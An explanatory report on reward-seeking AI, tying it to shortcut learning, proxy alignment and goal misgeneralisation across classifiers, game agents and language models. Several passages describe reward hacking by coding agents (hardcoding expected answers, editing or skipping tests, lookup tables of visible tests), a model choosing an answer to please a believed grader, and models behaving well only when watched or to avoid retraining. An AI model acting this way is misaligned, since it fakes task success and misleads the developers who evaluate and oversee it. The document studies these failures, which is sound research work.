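# Reward-seeking as the limiting case of shortcut learning and proxy alignment

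## The intended goal, the grader and the proxy

A trained AI system is reward-seeking if it forms a picture of the process that scores its work and produces whatever it expects that process to score highly. Developers try to build the scoring so that good work scores well, so a reward-seeking system and one that does what its developers want can behave alike for a long time. Machine learning has many older cases of systems producing right outputs for the wrong reasons, such as a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital took an X-ray and a game-playing agent that ran to the end of the level instead of seeking the coin. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) places reward-seeking in the same family. It differs from the older cases because the system has learned to target the scoring process itself.

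### Three things that ordinary talk runs together

Someone who says that a company trained a program "to fix bugs" may mean that the company wants bugs fixed, that it scored the program on fixing bugs, or that the program now fixes bugs. What the company wants, what it scores and what the program does can all differ.

The *intended goal* is what the developers want the system to do, whether or not the training process scores it correctly. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) remark in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that people mostly cannot formalise their intended solution to a complex problem, so they use machine learning to estimate it from examples.

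The *grader* is whatever scores the system's outputs. It may be a set of labels, a group of human raters, or a reward model (a second network trained to predict how people would rate an output). For code, it is often a set of unit tests, which are short programs that run the code and compare the result with the expected one. Evaluations before release and monitors that check the system in use are also graders. The *training signal* is the label or reward that the grader issues and that training uses to change the system.

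A trained system *tracks* something if changing that thing, and nothing else, would change the system's outputs. A *proxy* is something the system tracks in place of the intended goal because the two coincided in training.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two points where errors can arise. The outer alignment problem is to close the gap between the programmers' intended goal and the objective that training optimises. The inner alignment problem is to close the gap between that training objective and whatever objective the learned system has of its own. Careless unit tests create an outer gap, but a program can also develop an inner gap by learning the wrong thing from excellent tests.

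### How training uses the score

In supervised learning, developers collect inputs and label each with the output they want, such as "cow" for a photograph or "pneumonia" for a scan. A neural network, essentially a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, computes an output for each input. A loss function measures how far that output is from the label, and the training algorithm shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. After many rounds, the network reproduces most of the labels and, if training has gone well, also labels new inputs correctly. The procedure doesn't specify how the network should work out the label from the input.

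Reinforcement learning does not require a correct answer for each input. The system, called an agent, takes actions in an environment, and the grader assigns a number, the reward, either during an attempt (an episode) or at the end of it. The training algorithm then uses the reward to change the agent's parameters, so that actions that led to high reward become more probable in similar situations. In many set-ups, the agent never observes the reward.

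*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the training of classifiers and agents in one framework. Training looks for a function *f* that maps inputs to outputs, such as images to labels in a classifier or observations to actions in an agent. It selects the parameters θ by a score *s*(*f*<sub>θ</sub>, *D*<sub>train</sub>) on the training data. Two settings of the parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, can both score well on those data and still give different outputs on other data. Since the score does not distinguish between them, which one training finds depends partly on chance, such as the random initial values of the parameters, and partly on *inductive bias*, the tendency of a learning process to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well.

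### Where the proxy and the goal come apart

The *training distribution* is the range of inputs used in training and how often each kind appears. A *distribution shift* is a change in this distribution between training and use, such as when a classifier trained only on summer photographs is given winter ones.

Such a shift can expose a *spurious correlation*, a statistical link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but not everywhere people use the system. For example, most photographs of cows also show grass. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that relies on such a feature, works on the training distribution and fails elsewhere. Geirhos and colleagues trained a network to tell stars from moons, using images in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same layout,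 but no better than guessing when position no longer matched shape. It could have classified the training images by shape, by position or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It used position, and Geirhos and colleagues point out that it had no way to infer from those images that people meant shape.

*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when a system that behaved well in training competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations. In the main example from Shah and colleagues, an agent in a simulated 3D world earns reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, a partner bot visited the spheres in that order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers swapped in a bot that took a wrong order, the agent followed that one too, steering capably around obstacles while accumulating negative reward. The grader did not cause this,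 since only correct visits had earned reward in training. When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place. They do not count this as goal misgeneralisation because the agent was no longer competent. Their definition requires only that the behaviour fits some other goal, not that the system contains a representation of it.

*Proxy alignment*, a term from Hubinger and colleagues, assumes more about a learned system's internals. A proxy-aligned system has its own objective, which is a proxy that matched the training objective on the training distribution. Their example is a cleaning robot that tries to maximize the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. While the floor is the easiest source of dust, the robot cleans well and scores well. Once it comes across a potted plant, it may vacuum up the soil instead, because soil fills the bag faster.

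A *distinguishing input* is one on which the proxy and the intended goal require different outputs. Hubinger and colleagues also give an example of this. An agent in a maze receives a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training happens to be red. Reaching a door and reaching something red therefore earn the same reward in every training maze. A maze with a blue door and a red object other than a door would be a distinguishing input.

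### A coding agent with four possible targets

A coding agent is a language model that can read and edit files and run programs. Suppose its developers give it a software project with a bug report and ask it to fix the bug. When the agent finishes, the grader runs a set of unit tests and gives a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. The bug is that a calendar program rejects 29 February, and the report names the file that handles dates. The fault is in that file, and the tests cover a few leap years. The agent corrects the leap-year rule, the tests pass, and it receives a reward of 1.

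At least four different things could have guided it.

| What the agent tracks | Why this scores well in training | Where it parts from the intended goal |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the file the report names | Reports in the training tasks name the faulty file | A report blames the wrong file |
| Make the tests pass | The tests settle the score | The tests try three dates, and the agent writes a patch that handles only those three |
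| Do whatever the grader scores highly | The agent correctly believes that the tests settle the score | The agent comes to believe that something else settles the score, such as a reviewer who likes short patches |
| Fix the bug | A real fix passes sound tests | Nowhere, though a real fix can fail a faulty test |

An agent that tracks passing tests keeps working to pass them even when it learns that they no longer count. A reward-seeker tracks the grader, so the tests matter to it only because of what it believes about the grader. Højmark and colleagues write that a reward-seeker may go to great lengths to pass certain tests if it believes they determine its reward, but would redirect the effort if some cue led it to believe they no longer did.

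The remark about faulty tests in the last row comes from a similar example in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025), in which a coding agent's reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model. An agent that cares only about passing the correct tests misses the reward for passing the erroneous ones. So when the grader is flawed, an agent can score higher by pursuing something other than the intended goal.

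### Reward hacking and reward-seeking

*Reward hacking* is getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grader. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) describes programming problems in which an agent can easily cheat by writing the expected answers into its program or editing the test files. It reports explicit reward hacking by two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. *SpecBench* (2026) uses 30 larger tasks, ranging up to operating-system kernels. Agents develop software against visible tests, and hidden tests that combine several features then check the result. Some agents stored the visible tests in a lookup table and skipped the real implementation.

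*Reward-seeking* means representing the grader and letting beliefs about what it rewards guide behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of their work, describe a case that takes one line to tell. A user asked a model for a random odd number, while a stray block of metadata in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model, a late checkpoint from a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training, reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. (The researchers picked this transcript by hand, so it illustrates the idea and gives no measure of how common such behaviour is.)

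Reward hacking and reward-seeking do not imply each other. Højmark and colleagues mention a model that habitually marks difficult tests so that the test runner skips them. This model hacks its reward but may not reason about reward at all. Conversely, a reward-seeker that expects the grader to catch cheating has good reason to do honest work.

A system may seek reward for its own sake, or it may seek the grader's approval to protect another objective, for instance because a low score would lead developers to retrain it. *Deceptive alignment* is good behaviour in training that serves some other goal the system holds. The definition of reward-seeking from Højmark and colleagues covers reward sought as an end and as a means, since under oversight both make behaviour depend on beliefs about what earns reward. They also treat reward-seeking as varying by degree and context. A model might rely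 on rough habits of pleasing the user in ordinary chat and reason about graders only in coding tasks that resemble its training.

### High reward does not make a reward-seeker

A policy, the rule by which an agent chooses its actions, can earn high reward without representing reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues this with an imaginary robot whose trainer presses a button to issue reward when the robot puts trash in a bin. Training strengthens the computations that led to the reward, which are about trash, such as one that makes the robot reach for something that looks like trash near the middle of its view. The robot might later learn what the button does and still not be inclined to press it, because the computations that training strengthened did not involve the button.

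The behavior of real agents supports his view, at least for simple systems. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent learned to circle and crash into targets for points instead of finishing the race. This is reward hacking, but it falls outside Højmark and colleagues' definition because the agent had no awareness that it was being trained. The sphere-visiting agent is, if anything, a clearer case. It could observe its past reward and had earned plenty in training, yet it kept following the wrong bot as its reward fell. Højmark and colleagues concede that the boundary of their definition is not sharp, because this kind of awareness comes in degrees and different models may represent "reward" or "oversight" differently.

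Authors also disagree about how broadly to define "reward-seeking". *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses "reward-seeker" in its classic sense, for an AI that wants high reward on the current training episode. It uses "fitness-seeker" for a broader family that also includes an AI that wants developers to deploy it, whatever reward it gets. Højmark and colleagues broaden "reward-seeking" itself to include seeking approval from evaluation graders and from monitors after training has ended. A model that behaves carefully only because it believes a monitor is watching is reward-seeking only in this wider sense, which the rest of this report uses.

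Even the wider sense does not cover all *metagaming*, which is reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario the system has been given. A model can reason this way, conclude that a grader would prefer one answer, and give another because it is the honest one.

The standard fix for most proxies is to widen the training distribution. Developers add more varied inputs or environments, graded by the same process, so that relying on the proxy lowers reward. For example, if a coding agent edits whatever file a bug report names, they can add reports that name the wrong file. Højmark and colleagues warn that this fix may fail against reward-seeking. If reward-seeking is just another proxy, that difference needs an explanation.

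## How classifiers and agents come to rely on proxies

When several rules score equally well on the training data, which one a system learns depends largely on which its network picks up most easily. Image classifiers and game-playing agents both acquire proxies this way. Agents pose a further danger because they can keep all their skill while using it for the wrong purpose.

### Several rules fit the same data

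Shah and colleagues give an example without a neural network. An assistant learns to book flights for a user called Alice by finding weights that reproduce her past choices. It scores each flight by multiplying the price by one weight, adding a second weight for each stop and a third if the flight is at night, then books the flight with the highest score. Alice's real preferences correspond to weights of −1 per unit of price, −5 per stop and −3 for flying at night. The assistant instead finds +1, −5 and +2, which describe someone who prefers expensive night flights. Both sets of weights give the highest score to the flight she took, which is the first in this table.

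| Flight on offer | Total with Alice's weights | Total with the assistant's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Price 7, non-stop, at night | −10 | 9 |
| Price 4, one stop, at night | −12 | 1 |
| Price 8, one stop, by day | −13 | 3 |

The training data contain one more choice of this kind, which both sets of weights also predict correctly. Alice took the only non-stop flight each time, so her choices show that she avoids stops but not what else she prefers. The assistant then books the flight she would like least from a new list.

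*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this problem *underspecification*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many different predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain, which are examples that developers set aside during training and later use as a test. These examples usually come from the same source as the training data, so they contain the same coincidences. If most cows in the training photographs stand on grass, most cows in the test photographs do too, and a classifier that recognises grass passes the test.

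Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules by the tests they pass. A rule that overfits works only on the training examples. A shortcut also works on new examples from the same distribution, so developers can miss it. The intended rule keeps working when the distribution changes.

### Why training settles on the easy rule

*Simplicity bias*, a form of inductive bias, is the tendency of standard training procedures to find simple rules. This bias can favour a rule even when a more accurate one is available.

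Imagine a classifier that sorts bolts into sound ones, whose length falls in a middle range, and faulty ones, which are too short or too long. Of 2,000 training bolts, 1,000 are sound, 500 are too short and 500 are too long. The machine that makes most of the faulty bolts also leaves a darker finish, so 95% of the faulty bolts are dark and 95% of the sound ones are light. Length predicts the label perfectly, and finish predicts it correctly 95% of the time. But a rule about finish needs only one threshold, while a rule about length needs two, one at each end of the middle range.

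Suppose the classifier starts by guessing, which gets 1,000 bolts right, and then improves by adding one threshold at a time. A threshold on finish raises the total to 1,900. A single threshold on length raises it only to 1,500, because a classifier that rejects all long bolts, for example, still passes the 500 short ones. So the classifier adopts finish. It now passes 50 faulty bolts that are light and rejects 50 sound bolts that are dark. Adding the threshold that rejects long bolts would fix about 25 of these 100 errors, since about half of the light faulty bolts are too long. The first threshold gained 900 bolts and the second would gain only about 25, so a learner that stops when improvements become small will stop at 95% accuracy. If the factory later changes its finish so that every bolt comes out light, the classifier will pass all the faulty ones.

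Neural networks don't add thresholds one at a time, so the example only suggests that they can come to rely on an easy feature. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested whether they do in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They measured a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best accuracy possible with that feature. One of their artificial datasets had 50 features. The simplest needed only a single straight boundary but could predict at most 95% of the labels, because a tenth of its values carried no information about the label. Each of the other 49 could predict every label but needed a boundary with four pieces. The trained networks relied on the simplest feature alone.

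The same thing happened with images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle. One class showed a zero above a car and the other a one above a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. To see which half the networks used, the researchers shuffled one half among the images and left the other in place. Shuffling the digits reduced the networks to guessing, whereas shuffling the vehicles made essentially no difference. A network like this can also be very confident when the feature it ignores points to the opposite answer. The datasets were designed to bring out the effect, and Shah, Tamuly and colleagues only conjecture that it holds more widely. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) later rigorously defined the bias in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* and established it for networks with a single layer of units between input and output.

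A feature can also be easy to learn because it is prominent, even if the rule for using it is no simpler. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate a feature's *predictivity*, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its *availability*, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. In their artificial datasets, each example starts from two numbers, *z*<sub>s</sub> for the potential shortcut and *z*<sub>c</sub> for the core feature, which predicts the label at least as well. The network receives only a list of 100 numbers that mixes them:

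*x* = α<sub>s</sub>*z*<sub>s</sub>*w*<sub>s</sub> + α<sub>c</sub>*z*<sub>c</sub>*w*<sub>c</sub>

Here *w*<sub>s</sub> and *w*<sub>c</sub> are random directions, and each α sets how strongly its feature appears in the input. A straight boundary is enough to separate the inputs by either feature.

A single training step shows why a feature's strength matters. Suppose each feature is +1 or −1, the core feature always matches the label, and the shortcut matches it 95% of the time but is three times as strong in the input. A linear classifier (one that only adds up weighted inputs) starts with its weights at zero. Its first step moves each feature's weight in proportion to the feature's strength times its average agreement with the label. For the shortcut that is 3 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 2.7, and for the core feature 1 × 1 = 1. The classifier multiplies by strength again to compute an output, so the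 shortcut's influence is 8.1 against the core feature's 1, and the output follows the shortcut when the two disagree.

With enough further training, a linear classifier can recover, because the errors that remain all push it towards the core feature. Hermann and colleagues accordingly found linear models relatively unbiased. Adding one hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a lasting bias, and deeper networks were more biased. The core feature in their data was right only 90% of the time, so even an ideal classifier would have made some use of the shortcut, and they measured bias relative to that classifier. When both features were equally predictive, the networks favoured the more available one. When the shortcut was 64 times as strong, the networks over-relied on it even though it was right only 85% of the time. Hermann and colleagues also derived the difference between linear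 and nonlinear models mathematically for two-layer networks, using several approximations.

A feature can be prominent in an image simply because it is large. In a further test, each image had a circle and a square drawn on it, and the colour of each shape encoded one feature. ResNet-18, a standard image network, was biased towards the circle when it was the larger shape, even when the square predicted the label better. This may explain why image models so often rely on the background, which usually fills more of a photograph than the object does.

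### Shortcuts in image classifiers and reward models

Some of the best-known examples come from medical imaging. In 2018, Zech and colleagues studied how well deep learning could detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from different hospitals. As Shah, Varma and colleagues recount, the system was more likely to predict pneumonia for images from hospitals whose patients were in worse health. The hospital is a useful predictor within the training data, because patients there really are more likely to be ill. But it is not a feature of the patient's lungs, and relying on it makes the system more likely to wrongly predict pneumonia in a healthy person X-rayed at a hospital with sicker patients.

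In the same year, Narla and colleagues noted that their skin-cancer classifier was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler. Both shortcuts arose by accident, but Ribeiro and colleagues had planted one on purpose in 2016, when they trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using pictures in which every wolf appeared with snow. It called an animal a wolf if the picture had snow and a husky otherwise.

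Researchers have built datasets that make such shortcuts easy to measure. For Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues pasted photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, so that in training about 95% of waterbirds appear over water and about 95% of landbirds over land. A classifier can therefore get about 95% of the training labels right from the background alone. Its accuracy on the rare combinations, such as a waterbird on land, shows how much it relies on the background. These classifier results, which date from 2016 to 2020, show that training can produce shortcuts, but they don't measure how often this happens in today's models.

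The same mechanism can affect a grader. Developers train a reward model on pairs of answers that human raters have compared. Suppose the raters pick the longer answer in most pairs because longer answers usually explain more. A network can measure length far more easily than it can check an explanation, so the reward model may learn to score length. A language model trained on those scores can then earn more reward by padding its answers. This is an outer gap for the language model, although it began as a shortcut in the reward model.

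### Proxies as objectives

A classifier that has learned a shortcut applies a rule and need not have anything resembling a goal. Hubinger and colleagues ask what happens when the learned system is itself an optimiser, meaning that it searches among possible actions or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. Behaviour alone does not show whether a system is an optimiser. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle, but only its designer searched for a way to do that.

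An optimiser with a proxy for its objective can do well in training for two different causal reasons. The robot that maximises the dust in its vacuum cleaner is *instrumentally aligned*, because it cleans the floor as a means of getting dust. In *side-effect alignment*, the clean floor is a by-product. A robot whose objective is to sweep dusty floors as many times as possible scores well because its sweeping leaves the floors clean, but it will scatter the dust again if given a way to, so that it can sweep once more. More generally, proxy alignment requires something that raises both the proxy and the training objective in the training environment, so that a system pursuing it for the sake of the proxy also raises its training score.

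Hubinger and colleagues offer several reasons to expect proxies in optimisers. One is underspecification, which can persist even when the data contain enough information to identify the training objective. Suppose that training rewards light, that pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and that nothing else turns it on. The delay before the reward shows that it is for the light rather than the press. But a system that aims to press the button and a system that aims for light both press the button as often as they can. Training selects systems by what they do, so it does not favour the one that aims for light.

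Proxies also save computation. A system that pursued the training objective directly would have to work out which actions serve it in every new situation. Training can do part of that work in advance by giving the system a proxy goal whose pursuit usually serves the objective. Hubinger and colleagues compare this with human evolution. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to reason that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, but a child who feels pain can avoid the injury without that reasoning. They add that there are many possible proxies and far fewer objectives that match the training objective in every situation, so some proxy will usually be simpler to represent.

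These arguments concern systems that search over plans, and the 2019 paper gives no experiments to support them. It also acknowledges that there is no complete theory of when an optimiser will end up with a proxy.

### Agents that reach the wrong place

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments on agents, without assuming that the agents were optimisers in this sense. The best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Reaching the coin ends the level and gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers then moved it to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

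The agent had trained on 100,000 different levels, and their varied enemies and obstacles had taught it to handle new ones. It still failed because the coin was at the end of every training level, so the variety did not help it distinguish getting the coin from reaching the end.

The researchers trained a series of agents, varying the share of training levels in which the coin was placed randomly. Random placement in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. As a baseline for chance contact, they also estimated how often an agent would run into an invisible coin. Even the agent trained only with coins at the end of the level missed the coin slightly less often than that baseline implied, so it may not have ignored coins completely. However, when Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, their agent earned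 almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible.

"Run to the end" could mean that the agent was moving right or that it was heading for the wall that the coin had always stood beside. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases, and each time it went straight through and kept moving right.

The agent was trained with an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic gave its highest estimates near the end wall, before the agent had passed through it, and across 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. So the actor and the critic had learned different proxies, and the critic had not learned that the reward came from the coin, even though its only function was to predict reward.

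Three other games produced the same kind of failure.

| Environment | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese | Cheese in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with a coloured line | Reward for reaching a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Chose the yellow gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and chests | Reward for opening chests, with twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

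In the cheese maze, the researchers trained further agents with the cheese in random positions within a region of the top right corner. These agents still used location as a proxy unless the region was quite large. In the maze with the line, the agent chose its target by colour, but the test had no intended answer because training never indicated whether shape or colour mattered.

In the keys example, a means became an objective. Opening a chest used up a key, and keys were scarce in training, so an agent that gathered every key it could find scored well. In the test, half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way for them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many keys it was holding. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys were an easier target partly because the agent came across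 them more often than it opened chests.

They also propose a way to tell an agent with the wrong goal from one that has merely broken down. The method compares *p*<sub>agt</sub>(τ), the probability of the agent's path τ if it is pursuing some goal, averaged over possible goals, with *p*<sub>dev</sub>(τ), the probability of that path if the agent is a device that only maps observations to moves. Goal misgeneralisation has occurred if the agent earns little reward and *p*<sub>agt</sub>(τ) is on average larger than *p*<sub>dev</sub>(τ). They tested the method on constructed paths in a simple grid. For a path that led efficiently to where the goal used to be, it gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent with a goal had produced it. For a path that wandered at random until it reached a memorised route, the probability was 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes intractable as environments grow,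 so in practice researchers still judge competence by watching what the agent does.

### Correct rewards and unintended goals

The reward in all these games was correct, and none of them rewarded the agent for running right or for picking up keys. Shah, Varma and colleagues add cases of the same kind from quite different systems. They count a case only if the system could easily have carried out the intended task in the new situation.

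In one of them, an agent on a grid collects apples for a reward of 1 each and loses 1 whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which earn no reward but destroy a monster on contact. The researchers trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were nearly always present and shields were useful. They then let it play for 200 steps. Later in the game, it had often destroyed every monster, yet it kept collecting shields and gathered fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. As with the button and the lamp, the training data contained the relevant information, because the agent had received reward for apples and never for a shield. But always collecting shields scored well in short episodes, so the agent learned to do that.

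In another, an agent earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back more slowly when fewer are left. While the agent was clumsy, every improvement in chopping raised its reward. Once it became good at chopping, it cleared almost the entire forest and then earned next to nothing for a long time before it learned restraint. The agent's own growing skill, rather than any outside event, had brought it into conditions it had not met before.

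Language models can fail in this way without reinforcement learning. The researchers gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten worked examples of a conversation in which the computer asks for the values of two unknowns and then evaluates an expression. When they gave it 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. The model could do the sum, but every example included questions, and it followed that pattern even though the prompt told it to answer once it knew all the values.

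InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, is a less certain case. It gave detailed advice when asked how to steal from a grocery store. It may have learned to be informative from harmless questions and carried this over to a harmful one, which would be goal misgeneralisation. However, OpenAI had told raters during training to put helpfulness first. If the raters therefore preferred harmful answers, the training signal was wrong and the model had learned what that signal rewarded.

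A classifier that relies on snow mislabels a husky, but an agent that relies on a proxy can still competently plan a route and avoid obstacles to reach the wrong thing. This can be worse than doing nothing. The agent that followed its partner among the coloured spheres did far worse than random movement, which would usually have earned 0 or 1. Shah, Varma and colleagues caution that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so the examples are weak evidence of how often it occurs in practice.

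### Goals left over from earlier training

Many systems go through several stages of training, each with its own objective. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) examines whether earlier stages affect an agent's final goals. The researchers trained 298 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in small mazes. Some agents had one such goal, and others had two different goals in sequence. The researchers then put each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which it reached first, for 276 pairs of objects.

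Most of these pairs were new to the agents, and training had not determined how to choose between them, yet the choices were orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, similar to a chess rating. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would favour in about 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

Feature availability also affects agents, and some features carried over to new objects more strongly than others. An agent trained to find red crosses went to crosses more than to red objects, while one trained to find red diamonds went mainly to red objects and much less to diamonds. Both had been correctly rewarded for finding their target, and colour and shape were equally good guides to it. Black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest effect.

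Early goals also lasted. An agent that first learned to find blue diamonds and then red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although finding them had earned no reward throughout the second stage. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger, and it developed a weaker preference for the new feature.

Brown and Young explain this with a small mathematical model. An object's value to the agent is the sum of the values of its features, and training on a goal raises the goal's total value until it reaches a fixed level. If all features are equally easy to learn, the new feature values *w* follow from the old ones *w*<sub>0</sub> by the rule

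*w* = *w*<sub>0</sub> + [(*V* − φ·*w*<sub>0</sub>) / ‖φ‖²] φ

where φ has a 1 for each feature of the goal object and a 0 for every other feature, φ·*w*<sub>0</sub> is the goal's present value, and *V* is the level that training aims at. Take *V* = 8 and start with all values at zero. Training on red diamonds gives red 4 and diamond 4. If training then switches to red crosses, a red cross is already worth 4 because it is red. It needs only 4 more, which the rule divides equally between its two features. The agent ends up with red at 6, diamond still at 4 and cross at only 2. Had it trained on red crosses alone, cross would have reached 4.

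The full model lets features differ in how easily the agent learns them and allows training on one feature to affect another. It predicted the preferred object in about 88% of cases. A version that used only the last training stage was right in 77%, so an agent's final objective leaves out much of what determines its goals. The order of the stages mattered less, since a version that included both goals but not their order was right in 87%. The experiments used one kind of network in one kind of maze, with a single training run for each agent and at most two stages. Brown and Young are more broadly interested in how training shapes the values of the most advanced AI systems, which go through more stages and pursue goals that may not break down into features as neatly as a red cross does.

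## How more varied training data removes an ordinary proxy

Widening the training distribution greatly reduced the failure in CoinRun, even when only 2% of the levels had a moved coin. In general, how well this works depends on how common inputs that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal are in training, and how much score the proxy loses on them.

### What a proxy costs in training

Let *D* be the set of distinguishing inputs for some proxy, and let μ(*D*) be its share of the training inputs. Take two equally skilful policies, one that follows the proxy and one that pursues the intended goal. Outside *D* they give the same outputs and earn the same score. Inside *D* the proxy policy earns less, by an average amount Δ. Over the whole training distribution, the proxy policy therefore scores lower by

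μ(*D*) · Δ

When the coin is always at the end of the level, μ(*D*) is zero, so its product with Δ is zero however large Δ is, and the reward doesn't favor either policy during training. Any positive μ(*D*) creates some pressure against the proxy. Suppose reaching the coin earns a reward of 10, the coin has moved in 2% of levels, and an agent that runs to the end always misses a moved coin. Then Δ is 10, and the agent loses an average of 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 per level. If it bumped into half of the moved coins by accident, it would lose only 0.1.

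Whether 0.2 is enough depends partly on what else the agent still has to learn. If it dies in 10% of levels, learning to survive is worth 1 per level on average, five times as much as learning to look for the coin. Once it survives nearly everywhere, the moved coins become the largest remaining source of lost reward. Even then, the agent must sometimes reach a moved coin during training, because otherwise the training algorithm has no successful behaviour to strengthen.

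Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove that a small enough pressure may have no effect. They scale rewards so that returns lie between 0 and 1, and assume that training can stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. A proxy policy loses nothing outside *D* and at most 1 on each input inside it, so its average loss is at most μ(*D*). If μ(*D*) is no larger than ε, training can end with a policy that follows the proxy everywhere. In the coin example the scaled loss is 0.02, so training with an ε of 0.02 could still produce the agent that ignores coins. The theorem leaves out inductive bias, so it shows that this can happen but not how likely it is.

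They also looked for the threshold in experiments with a simulated mouse in small mazes. The standard training method, *domain randomisation*, draws levels at random from a fixed distribution. In one environment, the cheese was nearly always in the top left corner, and the mouse learned to go to the corner unless about 10% of training levels had the cheese elsewhere. In another, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and separating them in 1% of levels was enough. The 2% that worked for the coin therefore does not apply to every environment.

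### Giving rare groups more weight

A rare failure costs little because the average dilutes it. *Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or Group DRO, scores a system by its worst group instead. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, sort the training examples into groups by label and spurious feature. Their Waterbirds photographs form four groups, one for each combination of bird type and background. Standard training minimises the average loss over all the images, whereas Group DRO minimises

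max<sub>*g*</sub> (average loss in group *g*)

The size of a group no longer matters. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, but a classifier that relies on the background gets all of them wrong, and the loss on those 56 images can determine the whole objective. In practice, the algorithm trains on every group at once and keeps raising the weight of the groups with high loss.

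A large network can also reduce the loss on 56 images by memorising them. With standard training, the network classified every training image correctly, including the rare ones, but its accuracy on new images from the worst group was only 60.0%. Group DRO can't correct this by itself. Once the network fits every training example, the loss is close to zero in every group, so minimising the worst group's loss changes the network no more than minimising the average loss would.

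The researchers therefore kept the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, either by stopping training early or by heavily penalising large parameters. The table shows the percentage of new examples that each network classified correctly in the group where it did worst. CelebA contains celebrity portraits in which gender is a spurious guide to hair colour. In MultiNLI, the networks must tell whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" are a spurious sign of contradiction.

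| Dataset | Standard, full training | Group DRO, full training | Standard, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0 | 76.9 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | 41.1 | 41.1 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.7 | 66.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

Stopping early made standard training much worse on the two image datasets. A network that cannot fit everything must make some errors, and errors in a tiny group barely raise the average loss. Group DRO instead minimizes the loss on the worst group, so the network makes fewer errors in tiny groups and loses a little average accuracy.

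### Looking for features that stay reliable

Group DRO requires someone to identify the spurious feature and label every training example by it. *Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) needs only a record of which environment each example came from, such as the country where a photograph was taken. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives a hypothetical example in which 80% of the cows in one environment stand on green pasture and 90% in another. Grass predicts cows well in both environments, but the strength of the correlation varies, while the shape of a cow stays the same. IRM looks for a representation of the input on which a single classifier is optimal in every environment.

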